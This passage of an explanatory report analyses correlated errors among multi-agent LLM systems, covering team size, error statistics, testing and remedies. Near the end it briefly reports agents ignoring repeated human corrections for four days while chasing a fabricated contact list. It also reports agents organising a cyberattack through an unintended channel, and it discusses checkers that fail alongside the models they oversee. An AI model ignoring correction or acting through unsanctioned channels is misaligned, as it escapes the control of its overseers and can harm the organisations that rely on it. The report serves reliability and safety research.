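- Each later probability follows from the one before: P(k+1) = P(k) × (20-k)/(k+1) × (k+a)/(19-k+b). This gives P(1) = 0.082 and, eventually, P(11) = 0.0045.
- P(11) to P(20) add up to 0.019.

The majority is therefore wrong on 1.9% of changes, about 35 million times as often as it would be if the errors were independent. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations.

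| Correlation | Effective number of opinions | Nobody errs | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 36% | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.01 | 17 | 39% | 1 in 6 million |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 58% | 0.15% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 75% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 83% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 5% |

Mean accuracy is 95% in every row, so it does not measure this risk. Flawless reviews are misleading because they become more common as the correlation rises. Adding reviewers would not help, because at a correlation of 0.3 the majority of an unlimited number of agents would still be wrong on about 1.9% of changes.

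The beta distribution is an assumption, and it matters most for the rarest outcomes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) instead models a shared failure that is either present or absent. Suppose a shared fault makes all twenty agents wrong on 1.55% of changes, and each agent errs independently on 3.5% of the rest. The mean error rate is still 5% and the correlation is still 0.3, but all twenty agents now err together on one change in 64, compared with one in 5,600 in the beta-binomial model. A company that blocks a change whenever any reviewer objects would badly underestimate its risk if it used the beta-binomial model when its agents shared such a fault.

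*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested how well pairwise correlations predict joint failures. All 67 language models in the test were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few faulty answer keys could account for part of the excess. But a similar gap appeared on programming tasks, so pairwise correlations probably underestimate joint failures in large groups of models.

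### Links, shared models and common drift

Agents can fail together because they influence one another through links, because they share a base model or data, or because they all drift in the same direction. An operator can separate these causes by changing the set-up:

- If the agents work separately and their errors still coincide, the cause is something they share, such as a model, a source or a hard question.
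- If the correlation rises when they exchange messages, the increase comes from the links.
- If groups with different starting opinions all end at the same answer, the cause is drift.

In the three-agent debates run by Batra and colleagues, sharing a model and facing the same questions reduced the group's number of effective opinions by roughly one, and the links between agents reduced it by about one more. Drift is harder to notice because it leaves outcome variance low.

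Stock recommendations provide an example in which the models had no links and never saw one another's answers. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. When all three gave a call on the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously said "buy" 97% of the time, so they were nearly always right or wrong together. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy. The figures exclude days when any model recommended holding the stock, so they probably overstate how often the models agree in general.

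### How strongly models' errors coincide

Using models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more errors. It also reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company had disclosed a connection.

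In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

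*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because the human figures come from other research.

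Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p1 and p2, and their errors have correlation r, then:

probability that both accept it = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1-p1) × p2(1-p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table converts the published correlations into effective numbers of opinions.

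| Study | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | sentence inference | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Chen | difficult multiple-choice questions | 0.38 | 2.4 of 15 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | true or false claims, models from different families | 0.26 | 1.6 of 2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Zhang | stock calls | 0.96 | 1.03 of 3 |

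The correlation of 0.3 in the reviewer example is therefore realistic, and for some tasks it is optimistic.

### Effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna propose a scaling law for how the effective number of opinions changes as a team grows. They call it the Ringelmann effect, after an engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull as a group. The law assumes that the correlation in a team of n agents is c × n^(-β), which gives:

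effective team size = n / (1 + c × (n-1) × n^(-β))

- If β is 0, the correlation stays at c, and the effective size can never exceed 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size grows roughly as n^β / c. At β = 0.25, doubling it takes 16 times as many agents.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to n.

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to teams of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic word problems. When agents only rechecked their own answers, c was 0.34 and β was 0.25, so thirty agents were equivalent to nearly six independent ones. When they debated, c was 0.57 and β was close to zero, so thirty were equivalent to 1.8. A small pilot can predict the efficiency of larger teams. Fits to teams of two, three and five agents predicted it for teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5.5% for the Qwen model and 12% for a Llama model.

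However, these fits measure how often agents agree, whether or not they are right. Any two of the twenty reviewers with independent errors would agree 90.5% of the time, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's conversion would turn this into an effective team size of only 1.1. Yet the majority of that panel is wrong only once in two billion decisions. To estimate tail risk, an operator should instead fit the law to records of which agents were right. When Bertalanič and Fortuna did this for the arithmetic problems, β was near zero with or without debate, so adding agents soon stopped helping.

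### Designing tests for rare joint failures

If a system fails with probability f, the chance that 300 independent runs all succeed is (1-f)^300. This equals 5% when f is about 1%, so 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, a rule that *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies to agents that manage computer networks. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million runs without a failure. More runs are needed if any fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 132 if three do.

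Runs provide less evidence if they share inputs. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If a task always has the same result, the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Similarly, 300 runs on one model sample only one model, so they provide little evidence about others, including the next version from the same supplier. An operator should therefore repeat the test with several base models, placing each at the hub in some runs and elsewhere in others.

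Random error tests can also miss the agents that matter most. In a star network of 101 agents, 300 errors planted at random will land on the central agent about three times on average, with a 5% chance that none will. It is better to test hubs and ordinary agents separately, then weight each result by how often errors start in that group in normal use. Hubs also need tests with deliberate attacks, because Passaro and colleagues conclude that targeting them is the most cost-effective attack.

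Results should include the distribution over runs as well as the average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends reporting average success, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts, and the share solved in all k. A wide gap between the last two figures means chance decides many of the results. For example, a system with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt will solve nearly every task at least once in five attempts but only 33% of tasks all five times. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses parallel populations, much like the Music Lab worlds, to test whether early choices redirect a whole group.

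Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Remedies and their costs

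The easiest remedy is to collect independent answers before any discussion. Among agents that decide in sequence, this cut the risk of a wrong consensus by more than two-thirds. Skipping the discussion altogether may reduce accuracy only slightly. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debating teams and teams whose agents only rechecked their own answers were within five percentage points of each other in accuracy, but debate used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent. Collecting independent answers cannot, however, remove errors that agents already share, as Zhang's stock calls show.

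Using different base models to address that problem has had mixed results. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams, combining three model families lowered c from 0.85 to 0.54 on difficult multiple-choice questions. The ceiling on effective team size rose only from 1.2 to 1.9 because β stayed near zero, although they describe the result as an escape from that ceiling. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly. Varying the prompts requires fewer resources, and Yu and colleagues found that it lowered correlation by 16% on average.

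The next table applies these reductions to the twenty reviewers, assuming that the reductions carry over to this task and that individual accuracy stays the same unless otherwise stated.

| Panel | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| twenty reviewers, correlation 0.3 | 1.9% |
| unlimited reviewers, correlation 0.3 | 1.9% |
| varied prompts, correlation 16% lower | 1.4% |
| different model families, correlation 28% lower | 1.1% |
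| half the individual error rate, correlation 0.3 | 0.9% |

Making a group of models more diverse can lower its accuracy if the added models are weaker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. An operator should therefore choose models by their accuracy and measured joint errors, not by supplier alone.

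Diverse models can still mislead one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from several companies shared files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, despite repeated corrections from people.

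Fewer links can slow such spread. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimates that an agent with an unsupported claim passes it to 0.86 others on average in a ring and 1.21 in a heavy-tailed network. At 0.86 the claim should die out, but only after reaching about seven agents on average. Fewer links also slow agreement and sometimes lower accuracy, as in the sparse rings of Han and colleagues. A ring is also unusually fragile if agents follow a threshold rule.

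Removing links achieves little if the agents then talk for more rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agreement depends mainly on the number of peers each agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds. In teams of ten, reading two peers for six rounds produced almost the same agreement as reading four peers for three rounds. Another option is to keep the links but cap each sender's total influence, which otherwise increases with each extra link (*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, 2026).

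Outside checks are most valuable at hubs, where Xie and colleagues' message-checking layer gave nearly full protection with about half the overhead. The checker must fail for different reasons than the hub does. Suppose a hub errs 5% of the time and its checker overlooks 5% of errors. An error gets through in 0.25% of cases if the two failures are independent, but the formula for pairs gives 1.7% if their correlation is 0.3. Running the code or consulting an original document is therefore usually a better check than asking a second language model, but it takes longer and is not possible for every task.

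The last remedy is to limit how many systems depend on one agent. Suppose 1,000 organisations use agents from suppliers that each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, ten organisations lose their agent each year, regardless of the number of suppliers. But if emergency staff can cover for only 50 failed systems, the number of suppliers greatly affects the chance that more systems fail than staff can cover.

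| Suppliers | Organisations per supplier | Chance that any supplier fails | Average number of organisations without cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 18% | 0.9 |

Having more suppliers makes failures more frequent but smaller, so the limit should match the available backup. More suppliers also duplicate work and may make weaker products. The calculation doesn't hold if all twenty suppliers use the same base model.

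### Across organisations

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government in August 2026, explain why such limits are hard to enforce. They distinguish three settings:

- If one organisation controls all the agents, it can inspect them, mix their models, hide early votes and roll back their work.
- If several organisations share rules, none of them can see the whole system. They need joint tests, shared incident reports and agreed ways to pause it.
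- In open environments, nobody has the authority to impose such measures. An organisation can only restrict what its own agents do, for example by capping their rate of actions and their dealings with unknown agents.

An agent's owner cannot alone reverse a binding commitment the agent has made to another organisation. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend human approval for consequential actions, cooling-off periods for transactions, and circuit breakers that pause activity when many agents act alike. These safeguards are plausible, but the framework mostly lacks measurements of how much they reduce risk. Delays would also take away some of the speed that makes agents useful.

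### When variance is acceptable

Outcome variance does little harm when failures are visible and reversible and the task is easy to retry. Suppose a coding agent has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. If a reliable test catches failures, only one task in 1,000 remains unsolved after three attempts. A less variable agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks gains nothing from retries. Variance can also be valuable in research, where a team may try many ideas and keep only the best.

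Variance is much less acceptable when a decision happens once, cannot be undone, or spreads to many places. A payment agent that is right on average may still send the company's whole balance to the wrong account. When a decision is copied widely, repetition no longer averages out the errors, because a thousand uses of one faulty rule share the same fault. The total harm may also grow faster than the number of failures, as it does when backup capacity runs out.

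### Is this a catastrophic risk?

If a few base models run many important systems, one flaw could affect all of them at once. Evidence that more accurate models share more errors suggests that making models more accurate will not by itself solve this. Agents may also act faster than people can intervene. The July 2026 incident showed that agents can organise a cyberattack through a channel nobody intended them to have. Reid and colleagues add that a population of agents might acquire dangerous capabilities that no single agent has, so tests of individual agents could miss them.

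Most of the measurements, however, concern wrong answers to test questions. A catastrophe would also require access to something dangerous, lasting damage and the failure of every other safeguard. Agents that misread the same legal question will not necessarily take the same harmful action. Shared faults can be easier to notice than scattered ones, and one correction may repair every copy. Reid and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash, to which automated trading contributed, as an example of a destabilising feedback loop. The crash erased about $1 trillion of share value, but only temporarily. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents taking over shared infrastructure on a large scale.

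The disagreement depends largely on whether the safeguards fail independently. If they do, three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will fail together in one case in a million. If a common flaw disables all three in one case in 1,000, the risk is about a thousand times higher. None of the studies above measures how often such flaws occur in deployed systems. It is reasonable to treat joint failure as a catastrophic risk where the same few models control both a dangerous, irreversible action and the checks on it. Joint failure is an ordinary reliability problem for most teams that answer questions or write code under independent review.
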